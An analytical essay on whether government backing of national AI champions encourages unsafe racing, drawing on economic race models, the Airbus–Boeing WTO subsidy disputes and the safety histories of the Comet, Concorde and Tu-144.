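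It isn't clear which disasters a guarantee would cover, but the moral hazard is strongest for accidents large enough to bankrupt a developer and not large enough to destroy the state that backs it. After a true loss of control over AI, there might be no government to pay and no firm to rescue, so the guarantee would be worthless and a sensible manager would ignore it. After a small accident, the firm could probably cover its own losses.

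*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses "charity hazard", in which the prospect of public help after a disaster weakens the reasons to guard against it. This help can include emergency services as well as bailouts. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the companies responsible relied on public emergency services, though they may have repaid the government. The paper also points out that a serious AI accident might bring a regulatory backlash instead of a rescue, and a developer that expects a backlash has a reason to be careful.

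### Whether two rivals can hold back together

In the models so far, each firm chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, there is a chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β (these are not the exponents in Jensen and colleagues' model).

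If the danger is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, with a rate λ, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a slow pace.
- If λ is above (1 − g) × α, permanent racing is not stable, and pacing is.
- Between the cutoffs, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other.

A firm gains speed of 1 − g by racing instead of keeping pace with safety. If both firms race, each earns α − β for that extra speed, and a firm that races alone earns the full α. Holding back is worthwhile only if the danger outweighs these gains.

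In an invented example, g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.9. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and λ lies between them, so the firms may manage to pace. If governments add rewards for capability that raise α to 3, the lower cutoff rises to 1, above λ, and the firms can only race. A guarantee that covers half of each firm's loss has the same result without changing α, because the firms then act as if λ were 0.45, which is below the original lower cutoff.

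Faster safety progress works in the opposite direction. If publicly funded research raises g to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and permanent racing stops being stable even though the danger is the same. Gan's model is less encouraging. Making safety research 25% more productive would have cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs had kept the same speed, but they sped up, and it fell only to 66%. The models differ because in Gan's a safer technology reduces the downside of speed, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it raises the pace at which firms can advance without any danger. A research subsidy seems useful in both.

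Fudenberg and Koh also examine firms that hide new models for a while before releasing them. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices, and the harder it is to sustain a slow pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the least risk when they know nothing about anyone's capability, but their teams choose their precautions only once, so they can use such knowledge only to judge how hard they must push to win. In a long race, a firm can also use it to respond when its rival pulls ahead. Frontier AI looks more like the long race, which counts against champions that do much of their work in secret for their governments.

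### Paying for safety itself

A government can also subsidise safety work directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a developer that sells several competing businesses access to an AI model, which travel agencies, for example, might use as a chatbot. The developer and the businesses can both spend money on making the model safer. The businesses tend to spend more than would be best for the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. The developer may spend too little, because it can't charge for the whole benefit. A subsidy that lowers the cost of safety work raises the total spent on it, if it goes to whichever side is doing the extra work.

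A legal minimum standard also raises safety spending, without public money, but a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and looks at everyday errors, such as bad advice about a cancelled booking. The model also has only one developer, so it does not include a race. The result therefore supports earmarked grants more strongly for ordinary product safety than for the dangers that the other models study.

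Gan's model illustrates how much extra safety work helps when developers do race. If every lab devotes 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. The labs offset part of the reduction by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule, the same safety share lowers the risk to about 4%.

Gan uses this result to judge the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because every lab gains as much from speeding up as before. It could lower the risk if the audits led to more safety work, and the fall to 54% gives a rough idea of how much. The model cannot represent how well the audits work.

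Subsidies for safety warnings need similar care. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) studies a lab that can warn others about a dangerous capability it has found. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it also reveals the lab's progress, and a rival may respond by investing sooner. A subsidy for warnings lowers the risk of accidents only if it is capped and the lab has little to lose from an accident, which may well be true of a champion with a state guarantee.

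### How far the assumptions hold

Gan's percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the hurdle for three labs is only 1.7% a month. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, and no value of κ reproduces the assumed research share when the risk is below about 12%. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than their size, and the gap between two labs (53%) and three (75%) could be much smaller.

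Gan's labs also don't choose how much to spend on safety. If they did, they would move all the computing power that serves customers into it, because serving customers earns nothing in the model. Gan's results therefore concern the part of safety effort that consists of time. Jensen and colleagues do let firms choose their safety spending, but their firms need only computing power and cannot enter or leave the market. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims at many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them.

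Most of these models also assume that firms calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a simplified race where they chose between safe and unsafe development. Participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. This is only modest support for the prediction that a firm cuts corners when its rival pulls ahead, since participants in an experiment don't answer to shareholders, regulators or a ministry.

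For studying national champions, the largest omission in most race models is the government. These models take the subsidy as given, and no state decides whether to match a foreign one. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), partly fills this gap by modelling a leading country and a follower six months behind. In its model, some domestic rules that make the leader's own development safer, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, raise the risk for the world if the follower keeps racing, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

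Both countries gain if they pause together, but each must have time to react if the other cheats. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. In Gan's example, neither country has enough reason to stay in the agreement after about 19 months.

The time to react also depends on how much computing power the follower has. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If a government builds up its champion's computing power to match a foreign leader's, a later agreement to slow down may therefore be harder to keep.

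## The subsidy disputes between Airbus and Boeing

The governments behind Airbus and Boeing have spent more than thirty years trying to limit each other's subsidies. They signed an agreement in 1992, fought two long cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO) from 2004, and have kept a truce since 2021. In October 2026 the United States warned that a new European loan to Airbus put the truce at risk.

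### How launch aid works

Airbus began in 1970 as a consortium of European manufacturers. France, Germany, Britain and Spain funded much of the development of its planes through launch aid. A government lends the manufacturer part of a plane's development cost, and the manufacturer repays the loan through a levy on each plane it delivers. The loan is unsecured, and if the plane sells badly, the levies don't repay the full loan and the government takes the loss.

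An example with invented figures shows how this differs from a bank loan. A new plane costs €9 billion to develop, of which the maker borrows €3 billion. If the plane succeeds, it sells 500 copies and earns €14 billion before any repayments. If it fails, it sells 200 and earns €4 billion. A bank requires €4 billion back in either case. A government instead takes €8 million for each plane delivered, which comes to €4 billion if the plane sells 500 but only €1.6 billion if it sells 200. The table gives the maker's profit or loss in billions of euros.

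| | Plane succeeds | Plane fails | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loan | +4 | −6 | 60% |
| Launch aid | +4 | −3.6 | 47% |

Launch aid leaves the reward for success unchanged and removes 40% of the loss from failure, so the manufacturer will launch some planes it would otherwise have dropped. Something like this happened with the A380, Airbus's largest airliner. Airbus ended production in 2021 after delivering 251, and governments never collected the levies they had hoped for on later planes.

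Launch aid protects a maker against part of the loss from poor sales whatever the cause, including safety problems. If a design fault in the hypothetical plane drives customers away and sales fall from 500 to 200, the maker earns €10 billion less but also owes €2.4 billion less. The government has in effect insured about a quarter of the loss. This creates moral hazard, but the maker still has plenty of reason to look for faults beforehand because it stands to lose €7.6 billion.

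### How the United States backed Boeing

Boeing's support was harder to see. NASA and the Defense Department paid for research, such as work on composite materials, that Boeing could also use in airliners. Federal law exempted part of Boeing's export earnings from tax. Washington State cut its business tax for aircraft makers in 2003, while Boeing was deciding where to assemble the 787.

The European Union put total US subsidies to Boeing at $23.7 billion. According to Mondaq (2011), it attributed almost $17 billion of that to federal bodies such as NASA and the Defense Department, and also counted $4 billion in state and local benefits promised from 2007 onwards. A WTO panel later found subsidies of at least $5.3 billion. Both sides' figures deserve some suspicion. Airbus (2016) claimed that Boeing would not have to spend "a single dollar" to develop its 777X, thanks to Washington State's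 taxpayers. It made the claim while celebrating a WTO panel ruling against the state's tax cut for the 777X. WTO appeal judges reversed that ruling the next year.

Unlike launch aid, research money and tax cuts give a maker no extra help if a plane fails. Research money lowers the cost of a new plane before anyone knows whether it will sell, and a tax cut raises the profit on each plane sold. These programmes therefore gave Boeing less encouragement to gamble on a new model than launch aid gave Airbus, although Boeing's role as a major military supplier may have given it an implicit government guarantee that no trade case measured.

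### The 1992 agreement

In early 1992 a trade panel found that Germany's exchange-rate guarantee for Airbus was an export subsidy. That July the United States and the European Community agreed to ban new production subsidies and to cap development support in two ways, because each side relied on a different kind of development support.

- **Direct support**, such as launch aid, could cover at most 33% of a new plane's development cost. The maker had to repay it within 17 years. On the first 25% of the cost it paid at least the government's own borrowing rate, and on the remaining 8% at least one percentage point more. The government also needed a reasonable expectation, from an appraisal of the project, that it would get its money back.
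- **Indirect support**, such as the benefit from NASA research, could not exceed 3% of the yearly commercial sales of a country's civil aircraft industry, or 4% of the sales of any one firm.

The agreement limited launch aid without ending it, and European governments gave Airbus more of it for the A380. The cap on indirect support was hard to check because it meant estimating how much a NASA wing experiment, for example, had saved Boeing. A side that suspected the other of cheating could only ask for consultations.

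The agreement lasted twelve years. Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* that by the early 2000s Airbus was delivering more planes than its American rivals. On October 6, 2004, the United States withdrew from the agreement and filed a complaint at the WTO.

### What WTO law forbids

The WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures, in force since 1995, sets out what a complaining country has to prove.

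The complaining government must show that the other government, or a public body, made a financial contribution. Grants, loans, share purchases, guarantees and uncollected taxes all count. It must also show that the contribution conferred a benefit, meaning that the firm got better terms than the market would have offered. A government loan at a full commercial rate is not a subsidy. Finally, it must show that the support was specific, going to particular firms or industries rather than to the economy in general.

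The agreement bans a few subsidies outright, mainly those that depend on exporting or on using domestic parts. For any other subsidy, the complaining country must also prove harm to its trade. In the aircraft cases, the harm was "serious prejudice", which includes lost sales, exports pushed out of a market and prices held down.

A government that loses has to withdraw the subsidy or remove the harm it causes. It does not have to recover money already spent. If it does neither, the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's goods, up to a yearly value that arbitrators set according to the harm.

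A country can also act alone. If its own investigation finds that subsidized imports injure a domestic industry, it can impose a countervailing duty on them, which is an extra tariff that offsets the subsidy.

### The two cases

| | DS316, against Europe | DS353, against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Request for consultations | October 6, 2004 | June 27, 2005 |
| Main support ruled unlawful | Launch aid | NASA and military research, export tax breaks, Washington State tax cut |
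| Panel report | June 2010 | March 2011 |
| Appeal ruling | May 2011 | March 2012 |
| Still unlawful after later reviews | Launch aid for the A350 and A380 (2018) | Washington State tax cut (2019) |
| Yearly retaliation allowed | $7.5 billion (October 2019) | $3.99 billion (October 2020) |

In the WTO case DS316, the United States alleged more than 300 separate subsidies to Airbus over almost forty years. Simon Lester, in *The WTO EC - Aircraft Panel and Appellate Body Reports on Subsidies to Airbus* (2011), describes how the panel sorted them into five groups, the first of which was launch aid. To test for a benefit, the panel compared the interest on each launch aid contract with what a private lender would have charged for an unsecured loan whose repayment depended on sales, and found that the governments had charged less every time.

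Proving harm was harder, because it meant working out what the aircraft market would have been like without the aid. Europe argued that Airbus would have competed anyway. The panel considered several possibilities, including one in which Airbus never existed, and concluded that Airbus could not have launched its planes when it did without launch aid. It therefore counted the orders those planes won from Boeing as harm. It did not accept the American claim that the subsidies had also forced prices down.

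The WTO's Appellate Body upheld the core of this ruling in May 2011. The WTO's summary, which beSpacific reposted, lists launch aid for planes from the A300 to the A380 among the subsidies that caused serious prejudice. But the Appellate Body overturned a finding that some A380 contracts were banned export subsidies, which Europe would have had to withdraw even without proof of harm.

Military Aerospace's *World Trade Organization announces decision in DS 353 dispute* reports that the European side challenged ten categories of American measures in DS353. The Appellate Body found that NASA and military research had helped Boeing bring out the 787 sooner, at Airbus's expense, and that tax breaks had let Boeing cut the price of smaller jets. After the 2011 panel report, both sides had claimed a "sweeping" victory and then appealed, according to *The WTO Panel Report on Boeing Subsidies*.

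Europe and the United States then argued for years over whether each had complied with the rulings against it. In 2018 the Appellate Body ruled that Europe had not. According to ADS's *WTO reports on EU compliance in commercial aircraft dispute*, a summary from the British aerospace trade association, the remaining harm was lost sales of twin-aisle and very large aircraft. By 2019 the only American subsidy still at issue was the Washington State tax cut. Third World Network reports that the United States valued it at about $100 million a year.

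The arbitrators nevertheless allowed Europe to retaliate against $3.99 billion of trade a year, about forty times the value of the tax cut. They based this figure on the value of lost aircraft orders, and a small difference in price can decide an order worth billions. Washington State had already repealed the tax cut, but too late to affect the award.

Most of the firms that paid for the dispute were outside the aircraft industry. American tariffs fell on Scotch whisky, cheese and wine as well as on Airbus planes. EU Reporter's *Boeing WTO case* reported that Europe's November 2020 duties covered $4 billion of American exports. These included wheat and beet pulp pellets, according to *EU-US Boeing Airbus dispute*, from the grain trade association Gafta.

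The United States imposed its first tariff fifteen years after filing its WTO complaint about Airbus subsidies. That delay was tolerable for airliners, but a frontier AI model would be obsolete before a panel met.

### Safety was never the question

Neither case dealt with whether government money made planes more or less safe. The issues under the subsidies agreement are benefit, specificity and harm to trade, so the lawyers had no reason to collect evidence about testing or accidents. The Appellate Body issued its last ruling on Boeing's tax cut in March 2019, two weeks after regulators around the world had grounded the 737 MAX, and the ruling dealt with orders that Airbus had lost.

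In both cases, the Appellate Body accepted that government support had brought a plane to market earlier than the maker could have managed alone. The support was launch aid for Airbus and public research for Boeing. This finding supports the assumption, common in race models, that a subsidy speeds up the firm that receives it. However, it is an inference about what would have happened without the support, and nobody measured the delay. An earlier launch also doesn't have to mean less testing, since both makers still needed a type certificate, which is a regulator's approval of the design.

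### Smaller champions in the same fight

Canada and Brazil had a similar dispute over regional jets. Brazil subsidised the interest that foreign airlines paid when they bought planes from Embraer, and Canada supported exports by Bombardier. In the late 1990s each country proved at the WTO that the other was paying banned export subsidies. The WTO authorised Canada to retaliate in 2000 and Brazil in 2003, but neither country did.

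Bombardier then tried to build a larger airliner, the CSeries, with 100 to 150 seats, and ran short of money. The government of Quebec bought nearly half of the programme for $1 billion, and Canada's federal government also lent money. In 2016 Delta Air Lines ordered 75 of the planes. Boeing petitioned the US authorities for duties the following April, although it had not offered Delta a new plane of that size. The Commerce Department set combined duties of nearly 300%.

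In January 2018 the US International Trade Commission, which decides whether imports injure an American industry, voted unanimously that imports of the CSeries did not, and the duties never took effect. But Bombardier had already agreed three months earlier to give Airbus control of the CSeries for one Canadian dollar, facing duties that would have shut it out of its most important market. Airbus now sells the plane as the A220. Embraer arranged to put its airliner business into a joint venture with Boeing, but Boeing pulled out in 2020.

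Quebec and Ottawa paid to develop a plane that ended up strengthening Airbus, Europe's champion. Other middle-sized countries that back their own AI developer might well face the same choice between giving up and selling to one of the largest developers.

### The truce of 2021

On June 15, 2021, the United States and the European Union agreed to suspend their tariffs for five years, and Britain signed a similar deal two days later. The American suspension began on July 4 for British goods and July 11 for European ones, according to *Suspension of Action* (2021), a notice from the Office of the US Trade Representative.

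Both sides agreed to finance the development and production of airliners only on market terms and to award research money through an open and transparent process. They also set up a working group and intended to act together on what the American announcement calls "non-market practices of third parties". Bernd Lange, then chair of the European Parliament's trade committee, welcomed this part of the deal, which EU Reporter took to refer mainly to China. China's state-owned aircraft maker, COMAC, was developing a rival to Airbus's and Boeing's best-selling jets.

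The deal did not require Airbus to repay any past support, Air Freight News pointed out, and the two sides agreed only to keep discussing support still in place. Clete Willems, a trade official in the first Trump administration, found it "perplexing" that Washington had given up its leverage without getting firm commitments.

### The extension and the loan

The truce was due to expire on July 10, 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that the Trump administration's trade agenda for the year said it would decide in July whether to act. European member states voted in late June to keep their own tariffs suspended.

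The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1549 de la Comisión* (2026), the official Spanish text of a regulation dated July 6, suspends the EU's duties from July 11, 2026, with no end date. The Commission's reasons were that the United States had not reimposed its tariffs and that the facts and law behind the disputes had not changed much. It must keep the suspension under review and can take new action. Britain confirmed the next day, in its *Notice on the cooperative framework for Large Civil Aircraft* (2026), that its own arrangement with Washington continued. Europe's side of the truce still depends on each government continuing to hold back.

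On June 29, the European Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, committed €3 billion ($3.4 billion) to Airbus for research and development through 2030, and signed over the first €1 billion. It was the largest corporate loan in the bank's history. The bank's president, Nadia Calviño, presented it as proof that Europe could "support its champions" (Shelton 2026, *EIB announces largest-ever loan*).

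Boeing wrote to the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, asking him to demand a full account of the loan's terms. In the letter, which Reuters saw and GDN Online carried, Boeing noted that the announcement came four days after the EU had decided to extend the truce. It added that Airbus plans to start developing a successor to its best-selling A320neo in 2030, the last year the loan covers. The bank replied that this was "a normal loan, carrying interest".

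On October 26 Greer said that his office still had no details and that the loan might break the 2021 deal. He called Airbus the "national champion" of France, Germany and Spain. An EU spokesperson answered the next day that the financing was "fully in line" with the agreement. Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026), which reported the exchange, also quotes the spokesperson as saying the loan was "not launch aid for a specific new aircraft program". Marc Busch, a trade specialist at Georgetown University, told Rogelberg that Europe would not back away, and Rogelberg thinks the wider US-EU trade deal could also be in danger.

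Who is right depends mostly on the interest rate, which neither side has published. AirInsight's *R&D Airbus Benefits From European Loans* quotes Airbus's finance chief praising the loan's "highly competitive terms." This may mean the rate is below what private banks would charge, but a bank backed by governments borrows cheaply and may offer good rates to everyone. If the rate were one percentage point below the market's, Airbus would save €30 million a year on the full €3 billion, or about 1% of the €3.15 billion it spent on research and development last year.

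Greer would also have to deal with an awkward precedent. In DS316, the United States challenged twelve earlier European Investment Bank loans to Airbus. The panel agreed that the loans conferred a benefit but dismissed the claim because the bank lent to all kinds of firms, so the loans were not specific. The bank defended itself on similar grounds in July, saying that it finances thousands of companies a year. That defence may be weaker for its largest loan ever, because giving one firm a disproportionately large amount can itself be evidence of specificity.

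Airbus's appetite for risk depends more on whether repayment is tied to sales. If this is an ordinary loan, Airbus owes the money however badly its next plane sells, so it lacks the insurance that launch aid provides. The bank carries only the risk that Airbus itself fails. From the public description, the loan looks much more like the cheap loans that lower a firm's costs than like the guarantees that encourage excessive risk-taking.

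### Whether such rules could reach AI

The subsidies agreement is one of the WTO treaties on trade in goods. Frontier developers mostly sell access to their models over the internet, which looks like a service. The Appellate Body treated a similar case that way in 2009, when it held that China's commitments on distributing sound recordings as a service extended to recordings sold electronically. WTO members have never formally settled how to classify software delivered electronically across borders, so the classification could still be disputed.

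If AI access is a service, the relevant treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services. In Article XV, governments recognise that subsidies can distort trade in services and agree to negotiate rules on them, but talks since the 1990s have produced none. Meanwhile, a country harmed by a foreign subsidy may request consultations, and the other government must give the request "sympathetic consideration". The treaty also requires governments to treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than their own in sectors they have opened. This can extend to subsidies, but many governments wrote exceptions for subsidies into their commitments.

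The rules for goods would still cover some of the industry around AI. Chips, servers and robots are goods, so a government that subsidises its chip maker could face a case much like DS353. The rules are less clear for government contracts. The agreement's list of financial contributions includes government purchases of goods but not of services, so the panel in DS353 concluded that buying services could not be a subsidy. The Appellate Body set that reading aside without replacing it, after deciding that NASA's arrangements with Boeing were closer to joint ventures. It is therefore unsettled whether a military contract for access to an AI model could be a subsidy.

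Some rules outside the WTO do cover services. The EU polices aid that its own members give to any kind of firm. Since 2023, its Foreign Subsidies Regulation has let the Commission investigate companies that do business in Europe and receive subsidies from foreign governments. The regulation lists unlimited state guarantees among the subsidies most likely to distort competition, so it could plausibly apply to an American developer with a government stake and an explicit promise of rescue. The Commission would assess harm to competition in Europe, so safety would be no more relevant than it was for aircraft.

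Extending subsidy law to AI might not make the technology safer. A cap on aid might slow a race, which would help in the cases where Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing lowers safety. But a cap that ignored what the money was for would also limit grants for testing. Until the end of 1999, the subsidies agreement protected some research grants from challenge, though not those for civil aircraft, and governments let the protection lapse. A treaty on AI could protect safety grants in the same way, if it could define safety work tightly enough to keep developers from relabeling their ordinary research.

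Limits on subsidies would be harder to enforce for AI than they were for aircraft. The Airbus loan dispute is between allies and concerns a single, publicly announced loan from a public bank, yet four months later the US government said it still hadn't seen the terms. Support for an AI developer may come through classified contracts. The WTO's Appellate Body has also lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can stall the case by appealing.

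Both sides in the aircraft dispute also feared subsidised competition from China, which gave them a reason to settle, and they wrote that concern into the truce. AI rivals lack this reason because the main rivalry in frontier AI is between the United States and China.

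## Aircraft built for national prestige: the Comet, Concorde and the Tu-144

The trade cases dealt with orders and prices, so evidence about safety has to come from the aircraft and the investigations of their crashes. Governments paid for the Comet, Concorde and the Tu-144 partly because they wanted to be first. In 1952, Britain's Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. The British-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 then competed to be the first supersonic airliner.

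### How Britain backed the Comet

During the Second World War, a government committee under Lord Brabazon planned Britain's post-war airliners and accepted a proposal for a jet from the manufacturer de Havilland. In January 1947, two and a half years before a prototype flew, the Ministry of Supply and BOAC, the state-owned airline, agreed to buy Comets. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 12 December 1949 vol 470 cc2336-7* (1949), a record of questions in Parliament, the Minister of Supply put his department's spending on the Comet at about £4 million. This included the price of the first two Comets, but the largest item was the engine, which could also power other aircraft.

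Prestige was only one of the government's motives. The Ministry of Supply's *The Aircraft Industry* (1957), a secret memorandum to the Cabinet, stresses exports, savings in dollars and the industry's military value. It adds that after the war the state paid most of the cost of developing civil aircraft, at first with little hope of recovering much of it. Foreign competitors suggested that Britain was flying an uneconomic jet purely for show, but an article in FlightGlobal's archive said BOAC could refute this.

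The Comet's engines were economical only at high altitude, so it cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the day. Its cabin had to hold about 50% more pressure than usual, and the structure had to be light. Every flight stretched the cabin and let it relax again. Metal that easily survives such a load once may crack after thousands of repetitions, a process called fatigue.

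British rules required cabins to be designed to withstand twice their working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times its working pressure and tested sections of it at twice. The company and the Air Registration Board, which assessed aircraft for the government, believed that a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue. Nobody realised that cabins needed separate fatigue tests until about the middle of 1952, when the Comet was already carrying passengers.

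In July 1953 de Havilland went back to one of its test sections and pressurised it repeatedly. The section lasted about 18,000 cycles before a crack at the corner of a window ended the test. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its working life, so the result looked reassuring.

On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up in the air near the island of Elba, and all 35 people on board died. On April 8 another broke up near Naples, killing 21. The Elba plane had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples plane only 900.

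### What the investigators found

After the Naples crash, the government asked the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough, to find the cause. Arnold Hall, the director, had a tank built around the cabin of a Comet, and his staff filled both with water. To simulate each flight, they pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure, then let it out. Water hardly compresses, so a failing cabin would split instead of exploding and destroying the evidence. The cabin split at the corner of a window after 3,060 flights, of which 1,230 were real. Meanwhile, the navy had raised about 70% of the Elba plane from the seabed, and the wreckage showed fatigue at the corner of a window in the cabin roof.

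The cabin section in the 1953 test had lasted about six times as long because de Havilland had already taken it to twice the working pressure. That overload had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was highest, which reduced the stress there in every later cycle. No Comet in passenger service had gone through the same treatment. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, calls reusing the section the significant misstep. In 1956 a new British rule required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not been through earlier strength tests.

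### Haste or missing science

Lord Cohen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found no negligence. In the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), he concluded that de Havilland had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice. The company had done more than the rules required, and the regulator shared its mistaken belief about fatigue. Delaying the first passenger flights until 1954 would have let de Havilland finish its fatigue test beforehand, but the company would probably have tested the same section and got the same false result.

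But some of the science already existed. Aircraft designers had known since about 1950 that gusts could wear out a wing, and they tested wings for it. According to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, the government's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, whose hero predicts that an airliner will crash from metal fatigue. Hall's calculations of the stress around the windows supported his team's high measurements, and Cohen recommended that designers use such methods more widely. De Havilland's chief structural engineer also knew that the earlier overload might have lengthened the test section's life, but he thought 18,000 cycles left plenty of room for error. Cohen accepted this as reasonable at the time.

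Haste is easier to see in the decision to resume flights between the two crashes. BOAC stopped its Comet flights straight after Elba, and a committee of staff from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator concluded that fire was the most likely cause and ordered many modifications. The committee had no reason to suspect the cabin's main structure, and it considered fatigue likelier in the wings, where the load changes far more often. De Havilland's chief designer and chief structural engineer still believed that the 18,000 cycles had ruled out fatigue in the cabin. The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory cause and that it could not exclude a link with a Comet crash in a thunderstorm near Calcutta the year before. It still recommended a return to service, and the minister agreed. Comets were carrying passengers again on March 23,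 sixteen days before the Naples crash, while the navy was still recovering wreckage.

Hall's team needed about seven weeks to get a tank test running, so keeping the fleet grounded for a few more months might have saved 21 lives. This is partly hindsight, since Hall came to suspect the cabin mainly because the two crashes were similar. Nobody at the inquiry suggested that anyone had knowingly taken unnecessary risks, so it is a guess that prestige influenced the minister's decision. The public mood did not favour delay. Even after Naples, Time reported, London's *Evening Standard* wanted the manufacturer to speed up production of the next Comets. De Havilland instead suspended work on them until it knew the cause.

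### The supersonic race

The Soviet Union started work on the Tu-144 two years after work began on Concorde and rushed its development, according to the SFO Museum at San Francisco's airport. In 1963 the Soviet government approved a plan to have the first aircraft ready in 1966. The plane missed that date but first flew on the last day of 1968, two months before Concorde. It also went supersonic four months before Concorde. CNN calls the programme "a badge of honor" for the Soviet Union.

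On June 3, 1973, a Tu-144 stalled during a display at the Paris Air Show and broke up as its crew tried to recover. All six crew members and eight people on the ground died. The cause remains disputed, so the crash is weak evidence that the designers had skimped on testing. Competition for prestige did contribute in the sense that the crew was performing extreme manoeuvres, which no airline would attempt, at a show where the Tu-144 was competing with Concorde for attention.

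RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, estimates that the crash set the programme back four years. The Tu-144 carried freight and mail from December 1975 but no passengers until November 1977, and then only between Moscow and Alma-Ata. It was cramped and very noisy, and its systems often failed. AeroXplorer's *Supersonic Secrets* describes a January 1978 flight carrying foreign journalists. The crew reported several failed systems before take-off, but the plane flew anyway. AeroXplorer is a popular aviation site, not a strong source, but the story is the most direct example of officials accepting danger to avoid embarrassment.

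On May 23, 1978, a newer version of the Tu-144 caught fire on a test flight after a fuel leak. The crew landed it in a field, and two flight engineers died. Passenger flights ended nine days later, after seven months of service.

Concorde entered passenger service on January 21, 1976, nearly seven years after its first flight. The Tu-144 took almost exactly as long to reach its first mail flight and longer to carry its first passengers, so development time alone does not show that Concorde was tested more carefully. The amount of testing is better evidence. Concorde flew more than 5,000 hours before British and French regulators approved it, far more than an ordinary airliner of the time. Its manufacturers built six development aircraft, one of which first flew in 1974, five years into testing.

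### Deadlines, the power to stop, and the bill

| | Comet | Tu-144 | Concorde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the deadline | De Havilland, with an early state order | The Soviet government | The British and French governments, which let it slip |
| Who could stop the programme | The minister, on the advice of aviation boards | The Soviet government | Either country's regulator could withhold approval, but neither government could easily leave |
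| Who paid for failure | The state and the manufacturer | The state | Taxpayers in both countries |

The Soviet deadline was the most dangerous kind because it depended on a rival's progress. A government that wants to fly before the West gains nothing by flying a month after it, so every extra test puts the whole goal at risk. The FAA notes that de Havilland also wanted to be first, but the company spent more than five years getting from the first designs to passenger service. Britain and France had lost the race to fly first by 1969. The US Congress cancelled funding for a rival Boeing project in 1971, and the Tu-144 fell behind after 1973. From then on, no competitor was close enough to Concorde to make another year of tests a serious disadvantage.

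In Britain, the people with the power to stop the Comet were close to those who wanted it to succeed. Lord Brabazon, whose committee had accepted the jet proposal, chaired the Air Registration Board and sat on the Air Safety Board. Aircraft manufacturers and airlines each held four of the registration board's eighteen seats. Insurers, who lose money when planes crash, held another four. The manufacturer's own inspectors checked most of the construction work under the board's supervision, an early form of delegated certification. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report rejected a proposal for a second set of inspectors, on the grounds that the producer must be responsible for quality. The Comet's return to service therefore depended on people who already had confidence in it, though this does not imply bad faith.

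The Soviet Union had even less separation, because one government controlled the manufacturer, the airline and the approval of the plane. Yet it ended the Tu-144's passenger flights within days of an accident that killed no passengers, whereas Britain put the Comet back into service after 35 deaths. The Soviet Union lost little by stopping the Tu-144, since Concorde had already won and the plane served one unpopular route. Grounding the Comet meant giving up its lead over every competitor. Prestige may therefore delay a shutdown most when a programme is succeeding.

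The British state paid a large part of the cost of the Comet. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 24 February 1958 vol 583 cc10-1* (1958), the Ministry of Supply bought 29 of the aircraft for more than £9 million, without engines. Frank Beswick, a Labour MP, alleged that it had bought some of them only to get the manufacturer, de Havilland, out of financial trouble. The minister's spokesman denied buying more than the country needed but referred to a "rescue operation". In Hansard's *HC Deb 23 April 1956 vol 551 cc1421-2* (1956), an MP complained that de Havilland had just announced record profits, and the minister replied that the group did much more than build aircraft. The National Archives' *Development of Comet aircraft* lists a file on a 1955–1959 dispute over a levy on de Havilland's sales to recover the ministry's spending.

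This kind of rescue could encourage other firms to take risks, but it is much harder to argue that it influenced de Havilland before the crashes. The company could not have known how generous the government would be, and it lost its lead in jets, which no rescue could restore. Some of the money also paid for safety work, as eight of the 29 aircraft went to research, mostly for fatigue tests on the ground. Rival manufacturers benefited from what the investigators had learned.

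### The argument from prestige deadlines, and Concorde's reply

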